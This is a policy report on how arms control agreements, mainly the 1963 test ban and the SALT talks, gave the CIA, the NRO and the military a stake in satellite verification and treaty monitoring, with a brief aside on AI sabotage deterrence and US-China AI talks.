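# Giving security agencies a stake in verification and cooperative threat reduction

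## Why security agencies resist limits, and what giving them a stake means

Governments make arms control agreements, but organizations inside those governments have to carry them out. Intelligence services watch the other side, armed forces give up weapons or tests, and laboratories drop one line of research and look for another. Many of these are threat-focused organizations, meaning agencies, military units or weapons institutes whose mission and budget depend on countering threats or creating them. A government that wants an agreement therefore needs help from organizations that may lose from it. It can rarely bypass them, because they hold the technical knowledge and legislators want to hear from them before voting.

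The nuclear test ban of 1963 is an example of this dependence. American, British and Soviet negotiators had agreed in Moscow to end nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the treaty still needed the approval of two thirds of the US Senate. Time listed the administration's witnesses as the secretaries of defense and state, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed services) and the director of the CIA. The last three spoke for organizations that would have to work under the treaty. In June 1963, according to the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, the Joint Chiefs had judged a comprehensive ban incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided for on-site checks. In August they accepted a narrower treaty, with conditions.

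### What an agency can lose

The most obvious loss to an agency is its mission. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992, and its weapons laboratories had to justify themselves without tests. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) cites an earlier finding that the three laboratories and the production plants struggled to keep their best technical staff and to recruit replacements. The reasons included uncertainty about the future of the weapons program and attractive careers in private industry, so the end of testing was only partly to blame.

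Limits may also weaken support for military spending. In the State Department's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs' most serious reservation about the 1963 treaty was "euphoria in the West." They feared that a relaxed public would stop supporting the military effort. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), an excerpt from an advocacy film against a later treaty, ties the same worry more bluntly to budgets. A speaker complains that euphoria sets in after each agreement and Congress then refuses to raise conventional weapons spending.

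A subtler reason agencies resist limits is that negotiating them makes secrecy harder to maintain. In *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, an October 1971 lecture, CIA director Richard Helms told officers that the government kept a security barrier around satellite reconnaissance even though everyone knew the reconnaissance took place. He recalled that when the chief American negotiator described some details of Soviet long-range missiles, the Soviet delegates raised their eyebrows and took notes. Most of them were learning about their own country's weapons, and presumably also about how much the Americans could see.

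Security agencies also resist limits because they want to stay free to build or test whatever seems useful next. In 1969 the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed a mutual halt to tests of missiles carrying several warheads, provided that the Soviet Union did not start work on any more land-based or submarine missiles. General Earle Wheeler described the proposal to the secretary of defense in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*. The halt would have forced the military to stop a testing program already under way.

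Agencies can have military reasons for resisting limits as well as self-interested ones. The Joint Chiefs also argued in 1963 that the United States could not overtake the probable Soviet lead in very large weapons without atmospheric tests, while the Soviet Union could close the gap in small ones by testing underground. An outsider cannot easily separate such arguments from an organization's wish to keep its work.

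### Monitoring, verification and national technical means

Monitoring means collecting and analyzing evidence of what another party is doing. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the party is keeping its promises, which is partly a political decision. Officials often use "verification" for both, and Helms remarked that "monitoring" was the more precise word for watching an agreement.

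His example of mobile missiles shows the difference. The CIA concluded that it could detect a Soviet program to build them and roughly estimate its size, though detecting a banned program might take a year or so. Those are conclusions about monitoring. Verification also requires deciding whether the United States can tolerate a year's delay and whether a small breach matters. Helms held that a total ban was verifiable because the Soviet Union would gain little from small violations and American intelligence would detect large ones. The first half of that argument concerns Soviet motives, which monitoring cannot settle.

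National technical means (NTM) are the satellites, radars, signals collection and other sensors that a state uses to monitor a treaty without entering the other state. They mattered because Moscow refused the kind of on-site inspection that Washington considered useful. Wide-ranging limits had to wait for reconnaissance satellites, which had their first full success in 1960. Satellites let analysts count missile silos, launch pads and aircraft, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose. The Soviet government would not explicitly accept anything that looked like a breach of its territorial sovereignty, so negotiators used the phrase "national technical means" to avoid the word "satellite", and both governments understood what it meant.

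### Four kinds of stake

A stake is something an organization gains from an agreement and would lose if the agreement ended. The potential loss matters most, because an agency that receives a larger budget for supporting a treaty, and would keep the money if the treaty collapsed, has no new reason to defend the treaty.

A stake can take four forms:

- **Mission:** a job that exists because the agreement exists, such as checking the other side's missile numbers against a ceiling.
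- **Money:** funds, posts or equipment for that job.
- **Information:** evidence that the agency could not otherwise get, or could get only with more trouble. Helms expected an arms agreement to create a standing commission in which each side could question the other's compliance, and the answers would be information of this kind.
- **Legal protection:** a rule that shields the agency's work. The main example is a non-interference clause, a treaty promise not to obstruct the other side's national technical means.

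### New work and bought consent

A government can give an agency new work under an agreement, or it can win the agency's consent by promising that its old work will continue. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs asked for both in return for supporting the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They listed four "safeguards": an aggressive program of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories able to attract and keep scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity. The first three protected existing work, and only the fourth added work that the treaty called for. Even without a treaty, though, the United States would have wanted to monitor foreign nuclear programs.

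The bargain succeeded politically. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2009), a study for the US Congress, reports that President Kennedy put the safeguards into a letter to Senate leaders. The letter helped win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and the Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Chiefs also gave strategic reasons for accepting the treaty, which they said might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They wrote that these possible gains offset the technical disadvantages, but they still made adequate safeguards a condition of accepting the risks.

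This was a large concession if the aim was to slow the arms race. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground tests "a routine event". Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, made much the same point approvingly. In testimony quoted by Medalia, he told a Senate committee in 1971 that without the tests since 1963, the United States would have had, in place of the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles, systems at best a fraction as effective against defended targets.

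The military set similar conditions in 1972 for supporting the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) records that the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs called the agreements acceptable only with vigorous research, modernization of the forces that the agreements permitted, and money for the B-1 bomber and a new missile submarine. The agreements left room for this because, according to the Defense Department's official history, they limited neither multiple-warhead missiles nor the modernization of existing weapons. Admiral Thomas Moorer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled in the 1979 film that he was deeply concerned about the imbalance in the agreement but supported it because of President Nixon's firm commitment to modernization. Another speaker then complains that the government had canceled, delayed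 or stretched out every promised program. The film's makers were campaigning against the next treaty, so "every" may be an exaggeration, but the complaint shows a weakness of winning an agency's support by promising it programs. If the government doesn't deliver them, the agency may lose its reason to support arms control, and nothing in the agreement itself replaces that reason.

Promises can also weaken without anyone acting in bad faith. Underground testing made atmospheric tests less important, and staying ready to resume them was expensive. President Ford reduced that safeguard to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred any spending on it in 1993.

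Some arrangements are hard to classify as either new work or bought consent. In 1993, a year after testing stopped, Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to preserve the laboratories' core skills in nuclear weapons, including weapons design. Maintaining old warheads without exploding them was new work of a sort. Yet according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Congressional Budget Office found that the administration also planned research on new weapons at a scale "comparable with that of past decades", with funding that would probably fall short. The Arms Control Association's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program* (1997) describes a harsher criticism from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that the plan explicitly sought the ability to design advanced new weapons without tests and would undermine the intent of the comprehensive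 test ban that the United States had signed in 1996. The Energy Department disagreed. The Department of Energy (2025) also describes drawing on the laboratories' expertise to assess foreign weapons programs and to improve safeguards for civil nuclear power. Because the same knowledge serves both the old mission and the new one, it is hard to tell where the old one ends.

A generous package does not guarantee a treaty either. President Clinton attached six safeguards to the comprehensive test ban, and in 1999 the Senate adopted a revised set as binding conditions before rejecting the treaty by a vote of 48 to 51. Medalia notes that some supporters of a ban object to such packages because they think sustaining the weapons enterprise defeats the purpose, while opponents doubt that the government will do what it promises.

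### The three cases

SALT was a series of negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union that began in November 1969. In 1972 it produced a treaty limiting missile defenses and an interim agreement on long-range missile launchers. The two leaders signed a broader treaty, SALT II, in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Both sides relied on national technical means to verify compliance, and the CIA did much of the monitoring of the Soviet Union.

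The Nunn-Lugar programs are named after Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the US senators behind a 1991 law. The Soviet Union was breaking up, leaving its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the people who knew how to make them, in poor and unsettled states. The law began what officials later called cooperative threat reduction (CTR), foreign assistance to secure or dismantle weapons, materials and expertise. One branch, redirection, tried to move weapons scientists into civilian research or business. Its best-known institution was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), an intergovernmental body that opened in Moscow and paid former Soviet weapons scientists for civilian projects.

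AI sabotage capability is a state's ability to find, enter, disrupt or destroy a rival's AI project, for example by corrupting the software that trains a model or cutting power to a data center. Some strategists propose basing deterrence on this capability, in a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). An agency with this capability would be a threat-focused organization, and an agreement to limit AI could take away much of its purpose.

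The steps that Washington and Beijing have announced fall well short of such an agreement, because none of them caps what either country may build. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a dialogue on advanced AI, an exchange of testing methods and a direct channel for warning of serious incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents also reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

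Intelligence officials already have a role in AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the president chose the head of US intelligence to lead a federal AI task force. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* says the task force must keep the country in the lead, review AI risks and incident reporting, and report within 120 days. This mission rests on competition with China and would continue if any agreement failed, so it gives the intelligence agencies no stake in one.

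### Four questions for judging a case

Four questions serve as the test for each case. They are this report's own yardstick.

1. Did the organization gain something that depended on the agreement?
2. Did its conduct change?
3. Did the agreement benefit?
4. Did the old threat mission shrink, or continue beside the new one?

These questions can have different answers in the same case. An agency may gain a great deal and behave as before, or it may do its new job well while the agreement fails for other reasons. For the 1963 test ban, the answer to the first question is "only in part", because most of what the Joint Chiefs secured did not depend on the treaty. Their support helped ratification, which counts under the third question. The result on the fourth is poor because weapons development continued underground.

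SALT and Nunn-Lugar also differ in who received the stake. Under SALT, the United States gave work to its own officials, who observed Soviet forces from outside. Nunn-Lugar paid the former rival's weapon makers, so the paying government had to find out whether foreign scientists had left their old work, and another government could end the program. An agency able to sabotage AI projects would resemble both the observers and the weapon makers, because observing a rival's project takes skills close to those needed to damage it.

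## How SALT made monitoring Soviet weapons a duty of the CIA

Before SALT, the CIA's work on Soviet missiles was to find out how many there were, how well they performed and what might come next. The talks also required the agency to tell the president, before he accepted any Soviet promises, which ones it could check, and then to check them. Richard Helms explained this to officers at the National War College on 13 October 1971, seven months before the first SALT agreements. He was describing his own agency and said he hoped to persuade his audience that it deserved their support. The internal papers of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that managed American spy satellites, are therefore a useful check on his account.

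### Satellites in place of inspectors

The US government gave up its demand for inspectors slowly. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, dates the first doubts to 1965, when some American arms control officials argued that the United States could verify limits on missile launchers without inspectors. Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, publicly suggested the same in October 1967. From July 1968 the government was privately ready to accept an agreement without close inspection, but it kept asking for inspectors until the Soviet Union flatly refused in 1970.

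Satellite photographs made the change possible. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history drawn from declassified papers, CORONA satellites first succeeded in 1960. They dropped their film back to Earth in capsules, and several days could pass before anyone in Washington saw it. The pictures covered enormous areas and, though coarse, showed buildings, submarines and aircraft. From 1963, GAMBIT satellites photographed a few places in finer detail, which let analysts calculate such things as a missile's range. HEXAGON, which first flew in June 1971, combined CORONA's coverage with GAMBIT's detail.

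CORONA was most valuable to arms control because it let analysts say with confidence that something was absent. In 1968 American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. Analysts were willing to write this because they believed CORONA would have photographed any new complex. A ceiling on missiles depends on being able to make the same kind of judgment, that the other side has added nothing.

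Helms treated this capability as the condition for SALT. By 1971, he said, the CIA could tell the president definitely which treaty provisions it could and could not monitor. He also acknowledged that the government had developed these tools to fill gaps in its knowledge of Soviet forces, and that their use for verification was an added benefit. The United States had the satellites before the treaty and, given that purpose, would have kept flying them without one.

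### The Verification Panel

Washington and Moscow announced in the summer of 1968 that they would hold talks. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month stopped President Johnson from starting them, and President Nixon then delayed them further because he thought the government had not prepared enough. Some CIA officers disliked the second delay. Helms recalled that they changed their minds after reviewing the issues again and seeing what problems came up once the talks began.

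According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII*, the Verification Panel was created in July 1969, originally to evaluate whether the United States could monitor Soviet military activity under an agreement. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, chaired it. Helms sat on it with senior officials from the State and Defense Departments, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a representative of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Lower-level working groups drew on the same departments.

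The panel used what officials called the building block approach. Its staff took one weapon system at a time, such as intercontinental missiles or missile defenses, and first asked which limits on it the United States could verify by itself. They then combined these limits into alternative packages and assessed how confident the government could be of verifying each package as a whole, and how it would affect the strategic position of both countries. The panel sent a set of options to the National Security Council, where officials worked out the American negotiating position. Officials therefore considered monitoring from the start of designing a proposal, when they could still drop a limit that nobody knew how to check.

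This gave the CIA much unfamiliar work. The State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* show the panel asking the agency to map exactly what defenses around Moscow and Washington would cover, and how much protection each city would get. Intelligence officers also wrote definitions. Helms said everyone in Washington could agree that a treaty should cover strategic bombers, until somebody asked whether size, weight or range made a bomber strategic, and then where to measure the range from. Each government preferred definitions that covered the other's forces but not its own. The CIA knew the Soviet weapons best, so it helped compile the glossary, a task Helms described as "next door to drafting treaty language".

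In the National Reconnaissance Office's *Debriefing on the SALT Negotiations* (1971), a colonel just back from the talks counted 42 interagency papers written between the second and third rounds, of which only two or three reached the top decision group. One critic in the US Senate's *International Negotiation* complained that the Americans approached SALT as a scientific and analytical matter while the Soviets treated it as a political process. The American approach presumably gave influence to the people who did the analysis.

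Helms insisted that the CIA left policy to others, with one exception. It shared responsibility with the other departments on the panel for determining whether the United States could monitor a proposed limit. He called this subject the CIA's "special competence" and said its view carried corresponding weight. He also expected the president to hold the agency responsible for monitoring any agreement, so he wanted the text to be precise and to cover only areas where the CIA could later give an assurance of compliance or testify to a violation.

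Because the CIA would have to monitor compliance after an agreement was signed, it had a reason to influence the text beforehand. An agency that will be blamed for missing a violation has good reason to prefer limits on things it can see, even when other limits would reduce the danger more.

### From silos to warheads

Among Helms's examples, silos, launch pads and aircraft were easier to monitor because they were large and distinctive. A treaty could set a ceiling on them, and analysts would check compliance by counting. He thought reductions would be harder to monitor than a ceiling, but probably not impossible.

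Mobile missiles came in the middle. The CIA could detect them but only roughly count them, because launchers could move between satellite passes. Negotiators could either include mobile missiles in an overall total and accept considerable uncertainty about compliance, or ban them. A ban is easier to monitor because one confirmed launcher proves a violation, whereas a ceiling requires a reliable count. Even so, the CIA might need a year or so to find that launcher.

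Searching for mobile weapons was also demanding. According to The Space Review, the NRO determined in 1969 that looking for mobile missile-defense launchers would require photographing built-up areas twice every six months. In the worst case, this would raise the planned number of HEXAGON missions from four a year to six.

Warheads inside a missile were among the hardest things to verify because satellites could not count them. The CIA could not precisely verify a warhead's explosive power or accuracy either, though Helms thought its estimates were close. One drastic remedy was to ban all flight tests, which would freeze missile technology, but the Soviet Union believed it was behind in several of these areas and would not give up testing.

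In the autumn of 1969, a group working for the panel considered a narrower rule that would ban releasing several objects in space, as a missile with several warheads does. But American reconnaissance satellites also did this. CORONA and GAMBIT each carried two film capsules, and HEXAGON would carry four. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969) records one senior official's displeasure that the specialists could not find a workable definition. The NRO wanted a rule that would cover missile tests but not its own satellites. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO then went through everything a sensor might observe about a released object: when and where it separated, its weight, its drag in the atmosphere and its propulsion. None of these reliably distinguished a film capsule from a test warhead, so the NRO could not write the rule it wanted.

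Helms did not place weapons that did not yet exist anywhere on the scale. He would not promise to monitor a ban on laser missile defenses until somebody could tell him what such a weapon looked like. He proposed a limited first treaty, followed by continuing talks as technology changed.

The agreements of May 1972 fit these judgments fairly well. They limited each country to two missile-defense sites and capped launchers for long-range missiles, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. For mobile missiles, the two governments eventually took the first of Helms's choices. Under the ceilings they agreed to in 1974, mobile launchers counted toward the overall total, and the United States announced that it expected them to stand in the open where satellites could see them. Because the ceilings applied to what satellites could count, a launcher counted once whether its missile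 carried one warhead or several, which made the total an imperfect measure of destructive power.

The CIA's judgments only partly explain the outcome, however. The American military wanted to keep its own multiple-warhead program, and the Soviet Union wanted to keep testing, so a limit on warheads would have been hard to agree on even with perfect satellites. Washington also did not hold strictly to Helms's rule that it would accept only limits it could monitor with real confidence. For example, the missile-defense treaty forbade testing air-defense missiles against ballistic missiles. In the Department of the Air Force's *SALT Verification* (1972), Allen, by then a general, warned that a missile-defense weapon disguised as an ordinary air-defense missile would be very hard to identify from photographs. The Soviet Union could also deny the Americans the radio data from its tests.

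By 1977 Perry had no doubt that national technical means could distinguish a multiple-warhead missile from a similar one with a single warhead, although Americans were still arguing about the range of a new Soviet bomber. Negotiators also made weapons limits easier to check by satellite. The Congressional Research Service (1982) credits SALT II with introducing qualitative limits partly through counting rules and planned observable differences. Under a counting rule, the parties treat every missile of a type tested with several warheads as if it carried several, so nobody has to look inside. An observable difference is a visible feature that lets analysts tell two versions of a weapon apart.

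### A large effort with a small staff

Between January 1969 and October 1971 the CIA spent nearly 100 man-years on SALT, the equivalent of about 35 people working full time. Only four officers were permanent SALT staff. Helms expected the subject to last for years and wanted it to be part of the agency's regular work, so he decided against a large separate unit and drew on his most able people from elsewhere.

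Three more officers went to the talks in Helsinki and Vienna, where they advised the American delegation on verification and developments in Soviet forces. The senior officer was the delegation's chief intelligence adviser, but he was not made a delegate because intelligence was meant to stay separate from policy.

Helms did not mention that this arrangement gave the CIA less of a stake in arms control than a big SALT division would have. Such a division's jobs, promotions and budget would have depended on arms control, so its managers would have had reason to defend the process, whereas four people were too few to be much of a constituency for it. Most of the officers who did the work could have gone back to their ordinary analysis of Soviet forces if the talks had failed, watching many of the same missiles.

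The work continued after the signing. *SALT Verification Panel Meeting* (Weiss, 1973) describes a session that September, which opened with a CIA briefing on recent intelligence. Participants then discussed whether new Soviet multiple-warhead missiles would need modified silos.

### Did verification become a priority?

Helms predicted that the work would change how the United States collected intelligence. Until then, he said, collection had aimed to fill gaps in intelligence, and verification had benefited from the results. Now the government would have to treat verification as "a priority in and of itself" and look for collection techniques designed for it. Satellite coverage would also be scheduled more around monitoring an agreement than around filling gaps. It would have to be regular and reliable, and at times more frequent than the country would otherwise need.

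The National Reconnaissance Office's *Background Paper on Arms Control Satellites* contains the most direct evidence against him. The paper is undated but probably comes from after the 1972 agreements, because it describes satellites as already serving SALT verification. It states that there were "presently no stated SALT verification requirements". Issues usually came up when someone studying photographs noticed unusual activity, and the concern then went up to the Verification Panel. According to the paper, a standing list of requirements would help in deciding what kind of sensor the treaty needed.

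This claim looks too sweeping in light of other NRO papers. In April 1972, a month before the signing, Murphy (1972) wrote *SALT Collection Requirements* to the committees that set satellite targets. He told them that existing guidance had given "a clear statement of general need" for SALT monitoring, along with detailed instructions for particular missions. He found the guidance quite comprehensive, but asked the committees to check whether it was adequate for the weeks before Nixon's summit in Moscow.

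Allen, who ran the NRO's satellite development office in Los Angeles, was less satisfied that August. He had received very little guidance on how the provisions of SALT should influence his planning. He had asked colleagues in the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) for help, without success, and found a written reply from the NSA too general to be very useful. Read together, the three papers most likely mean that the government told the NRO that SALT monitoring mattered, and told it what to photograph on particular missions, but did not say what evidence each clause of the treaty required.

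Allen tried to do some of that himself. He argued that the American interpretation of the missile-defense treaty now implied "a firm obligation to provide the necessary intelligence", and a contractor worked out how one satellite system could detect a series of hypothetical violations. Bradburn (1972), in *Capabilities for SALT Verification*, passed on Allen's view that verification should be the main consideration in any change to that system's design. Helms had predicted this, but the proposal came from an officer who was asking for guidance he lacked.

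However, a memo attached to Bradburn (1972), *SALT and NRP Systems*, reports a statement at a September meeting that collection would focus mainly on threats to the United States, "whether covered by treaty or not". The memo adds that American intelligence would want to know about multiple warheads even if no treaty ever banned them.

HEXAGON launches fell from three a year in 1972 and 1973 to two a year in 1974 and 1975, and to one a year after that. The Space Review attributes the decline to capable and steadily improving systems, which let the NRO verify the treaty with fewer launches. Launch figures are therefore a poor measure of how often the satellites photographed their targets. An April 1972 study, which assumed no increase in launches, found that treaty monitoring might in some circumstances affect coverage of other targets. This suggests that SALT had some influence on what the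 satellites photographed. Helms was right that verification would become a recognized duty, but in these years the satellites still mainly searched for threats, as they had before SALT.

### Whether the CIA had a stake

Helms told the officers that the CIA as an institution was neither for nor against an arms control treaty. In the same lecture he said that, as an old hand in an agency often accused of housing Cold Warriors, he would be "extremely gratified" to see its work make real limits on the arms race possible. The two statements are consistent if the first was a rule for his staff and the second a personal hope. But the hope also concerned the agency's reputation, because a treaty that rested on CIA monitoring would show what its satellites and analysts could do. Neutrality was in the agency's interest too. Helms feared that any suspicion of bias would destroy its usefulness, and later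 disputes over Soviet compliance would test whether he was right.

Before the SALT negotiations opened, the prospect of them was enough to win the CIA a budget fight. In the spring of 1969 the Nixon administration canceled HEXAGON to save money. A CIA official quickly wrote a series of papers pointing out that the American proposals for SALT assumed HEXAGON's photographs would be available. Nixon restored the program and canceled a rival satellite, whose pictures the agency had argued would be blurred.

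Complaints from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) about CIA drafting are harder to reconcile with Helms's claim of neutrality. In the NRO's *Verification Papers* (1970), an Air Force major objected that several SALT papers drafted by the CIA were "overly optimistic" about what American systems could verify. He and his colleagues had added some pessimism to the papers on fixed and mobile missiles, but he complained that he found no mention of problems such as bad weather. Another draft included some caution about concealment and subtle upgrading, but he feared its overall tone would lead the National Security Council to place "blind" faith in American collection systems. Two months later, in a memo attached to Naka's *Consultation to Verification Panel Working Group* (1971), a colleague complained of "patent optimism" in the drafts and of other agencies describing the NRO's capabilities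 on its behalf.

These complaints don't establish that the CIA was bending its judgments to get an agreement, though an agency that wanted a treaty, or wanted to be indispensable to one, might well write as the CIA did. CIA analysts may not have known the engineering limits as well as the people who ran the satellites. The NRO also had its own reason to keep expectations low, since it would have to meet them. Another NRO officer wrote in January 1971 that all parties seemed too optimistic, which makes it harder to single out the CIA, and he added that the agencies had since agreed on a realistic assessment. Helms was frank about mobile missiles and warheads in his lecture that autumn. The complaints do show that the CIA's judgments needed checking by someone with different interests.

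If the talks had collapsed in 1971, the CIA would have lost its influence on the Verification Panel and a good argument for expensive satellites. It would have kept its existing satellites, almost all of its SALT staff and the job of watching Soviet missiles, which would probably have become more urgent. So the CIA had a small stake in SALT, more in influence than in jobs or money. Much of that stake depended on the negotiations continuing, whether or not they produced a treaty.

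### The Pentagon and the Soviet side

SALT reopened an old question for the military about who should judge Soviet weapons. In *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, Smith describes a long struggle over this in the early 1950s between the armed services and the civilian agencies. In 1952 the Defense Department's intelligence agencies emerged with primary responsibility for analyzing weapons, but the CIA kept building its own expertise and in 1963 gathered it into a single directorate. The Verification Panel then gave that expertise a direct channel to the White House. The services may have resented this, but Smith does not connect the earlier rivalry with their behavior in SALT.

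The Joint Chiefs saw an opportunity in verification. The National Reconnaissance Office's *JCS Paper* (1972) concerns their proposal, made days after the signing, to upgrade and expand national technical means for SALT. The defense secretary was meanwhile telling a congressional committee about more intelligence resources for verification. But the NRO replied to the Chiefs that satellite improvements did not depend on SALT and that the intelligence budget limited them. The final version of the Chiefs' paper left these comments out. A colonel on the NRO staff then urged the agency's director to remind the defense secretary that Congress already funded the satellites for reasons largely independent of SALT. He also worried that committees would be confused about who spoke for the satellite budget.

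The NRO was in effect declining a stake in verification. Funding justified by a treaty may end if the treaty does, and an agency that can already justify its budget by citing an enemy has little reason to take that risk.

There is much less evidence about the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own analytical service. Helms did not list it among the panel's members. It gave Allen no useful help in August 1972, but by October, according to Bradburn, it had a study of how well different satellite systems served SALT. The study shows that the DIA did some of the work, but not whether the agency gained anything by it or cared whether the agreements lasted.

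There is evidence about the Soviet government's attitude but almost none about its intelligence services. Soviet spokesmen were still calling satellite espionage unlawful in 1960. National Reconnaissance Office staff later noted that by July 1963 Premier Khrushchev had reportedly conceded that satellites could be used for disarmament inspection. The Soviet Union had its own program by then, and in 1970 it launched about three times as many reconnaissance satellites as the United States. Soviet negotiators privately told the Americans that they wanted to keep this capability. According to Helms, Moscow also accepted that an agreement would lose its validity if either side could no longer verify it.

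Soviet intelligence may have had less to gain from a monitoring role, because the United States, as an open society, already published much of what it would have needed to collect. Helms found that Moscow controlled its delegation very closely, and the delegates who took notes on their own country's missiles had evidently been told little about them. This suggests that the Soviet military guarded its information closely, but it doesn't show whether the KGB or Soviet military intelligence helped decide what Moscow could monitor, or whether either would have lost anything if SALT had ended. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans who observed the Soviet delegation at the talks.

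## What arms treaties gave the intelligence agencies in law, data and money

The SALT agreements of May 1972 brought American intelligence few new jobs and no immediate increase in money, but they contained a Soviet promise not to interfere with American satellites. Later treaties also supplied information that satellites could not collect. Both benefits depended on a treaty staying in force, which gave the agencies a stake in preserving it. It is much less clear whether their funding ever depended on a treaty in the same way.

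### The promise not to interfere

Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement on missile launchers make the promise in almost identical words. In both articles, the first paragraph commits each country to use its own national technical means to check compliance, consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law". The second forbids interference with the other country's means, as long as they operate that way. The third forbids deliberate concealment that impedes verification, but lets both countries keep their existing practices for building, converting and overhauling weapons.

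Jamming a satellite's radio link or blinding its camera with a laser would violate the second paragraph. Covering new silos to prevent anyone from counting them would violate the third. A factory that had always assembled missiles under a roof could continue to do so.

American agencies worried about interference before they had this promise. In October 1970 the Soviet Union ran a series of anti-satellite tests, and French newspapers reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. According to The Space Review, the NRO had no sign of such an attack, but the reports made NATO officials fear that SALT might not produce a specific clause on interference. The NRO was also unhappy that allies were discussing its satellites at all.

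The American legal position was also delicate. The NRO's *Satellite Contingency Planning* (1971) discussed responses to apparent Soviet interference with a satellite, and warned that a defensive reaction might suggest the United States lacked a "full and legal right" to cross Soviet territory through space.

By early 1972 the negotiators had a draft of Article XII, but the American agencies disagreed about whether it was enough. The United States had planned to add a statement that neither country need change how it currently used its technical means. The Soviet delegation first agreed not to respond, then said in February that it would reply that the article needed no interpretation. The Joint Chiefs wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, and the defense secretary's office wanted at least a formal American one. The CIA, the State Department and the arms control agency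 wanted neither. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, noted speculation that without a statement Moscow might someday challenge American satellites or listening posts in other countries.

### What the clauses left open

Coyle's concern was reasonable, because the protection had several gaps. Harris examined them in *Breakout*, a draft that the Rand Corporation prepared for the US arms control agency in about 1977. The clauses protected satellites only while they checked the treaties' own provisions. Hiding a new missile silo would be a breach, but hiding an improvement in warhead accuracy would not, because neither agreement limited accuracy. Harris found "virtually no legal duty" to leave a satellite alone while it gathered other intelligence. He complained that the law mostly protected evidence that was easy to see and often less important.

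The reference to international law was another weakness. Since 1960 Soviet writers had distinguished between lawful observation from space and unlawful espionage, so Moscow could in principle declare that a particular satellite was spying and had lost its protection. Some Americans answered that about 14 years of undisturbed flights had created customary international law. The draft rejects this argument because the Soviet Union had never accepted a right to spy from space.

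Newer satellites made the distinction harder to maintain because they could send pictures to the ground almost immediately, which made them useful to commanders in battle as well as to treaty analysts. Harris thought this might erode their legal protection. The draft also includes the counterargument that, in a war, Soviet leaders would decide whether to attack a satellite based mainly on how much it was helping the enemy, and less on its treaty role.

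Harris was looking for ways the Soviet Union might prepare a sudden escape from the treaties, and the draft had not gone through Rand's usual review, so it is probably pessimistic. But the NRO had trouble using even the protection it had. When a Soviet missile-defense radar near Moscow illuminated an American signals satellite, the State Department wanted to protest, but the NRO objected because doing so would reveal that the satellite had recorded the radar.

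### Why nobody named the satellites

The phrase "national technical means" let Moscow accept satellites without openly accepting a breach of its sovereignty. In *Revelation of "Fact Of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, a memo to the defense secretary, Tucker, McLucas and colleagues thought that if the United States admitted to satellite reconnaissance, it would embarrass Soviet leaders mainly because their own military and security services, and their allies, would put pressure on them. Those services might respond with more concealment, or with anti-satellite weapons they would otherwise not need.

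American officials also preferred to say nothing publicly about reconnaissance satellites. Tucker and his colleagues, one of whom ran the NRO, feared that a public admission would lead other countries to object and perhaps try to have satellite reconnaissance declared illegal. They also doubted that officials could admit the satellites existed and then refuse to discuss them. They expected details to leak, which might show the Soviet Union where it could cheat.

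In May 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed an openly acknowledged satellite used only to verify arms agreements, so that neither government would have to disclose its secret satellites. The administration did not accept the idea. Such a satellite would have had no reason to exist without a treaty, so its operators would have had a much larger stake in arms control than the NRO did.

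Even so, Tucker and colleagues acknowledged that the NRO had gained from the agreements, which formally recognized technical means, provided a forum for discussing problems with the Soviet Union, and ensured non-interference "as long as the treaty is in force". The State Department described that forum, the Standing Consultative Commission, as a body to help carry out the treaty and consider questions that arose. All these benefits would weaken or disappear if the ABM Treaty ended.

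### From permission to look to a supply of data

The 1972 clauses barred each country from obstructing the other's intelligence collection but did not require either to hand anything over. In a 1977 paper, the NRO observed that the United States had accepted arms limits on the assumption that satellites and related systems could provide conclusive evidence of a violation. Later treaties made that assumption less important by requiring the parties to supply evidence themselves.

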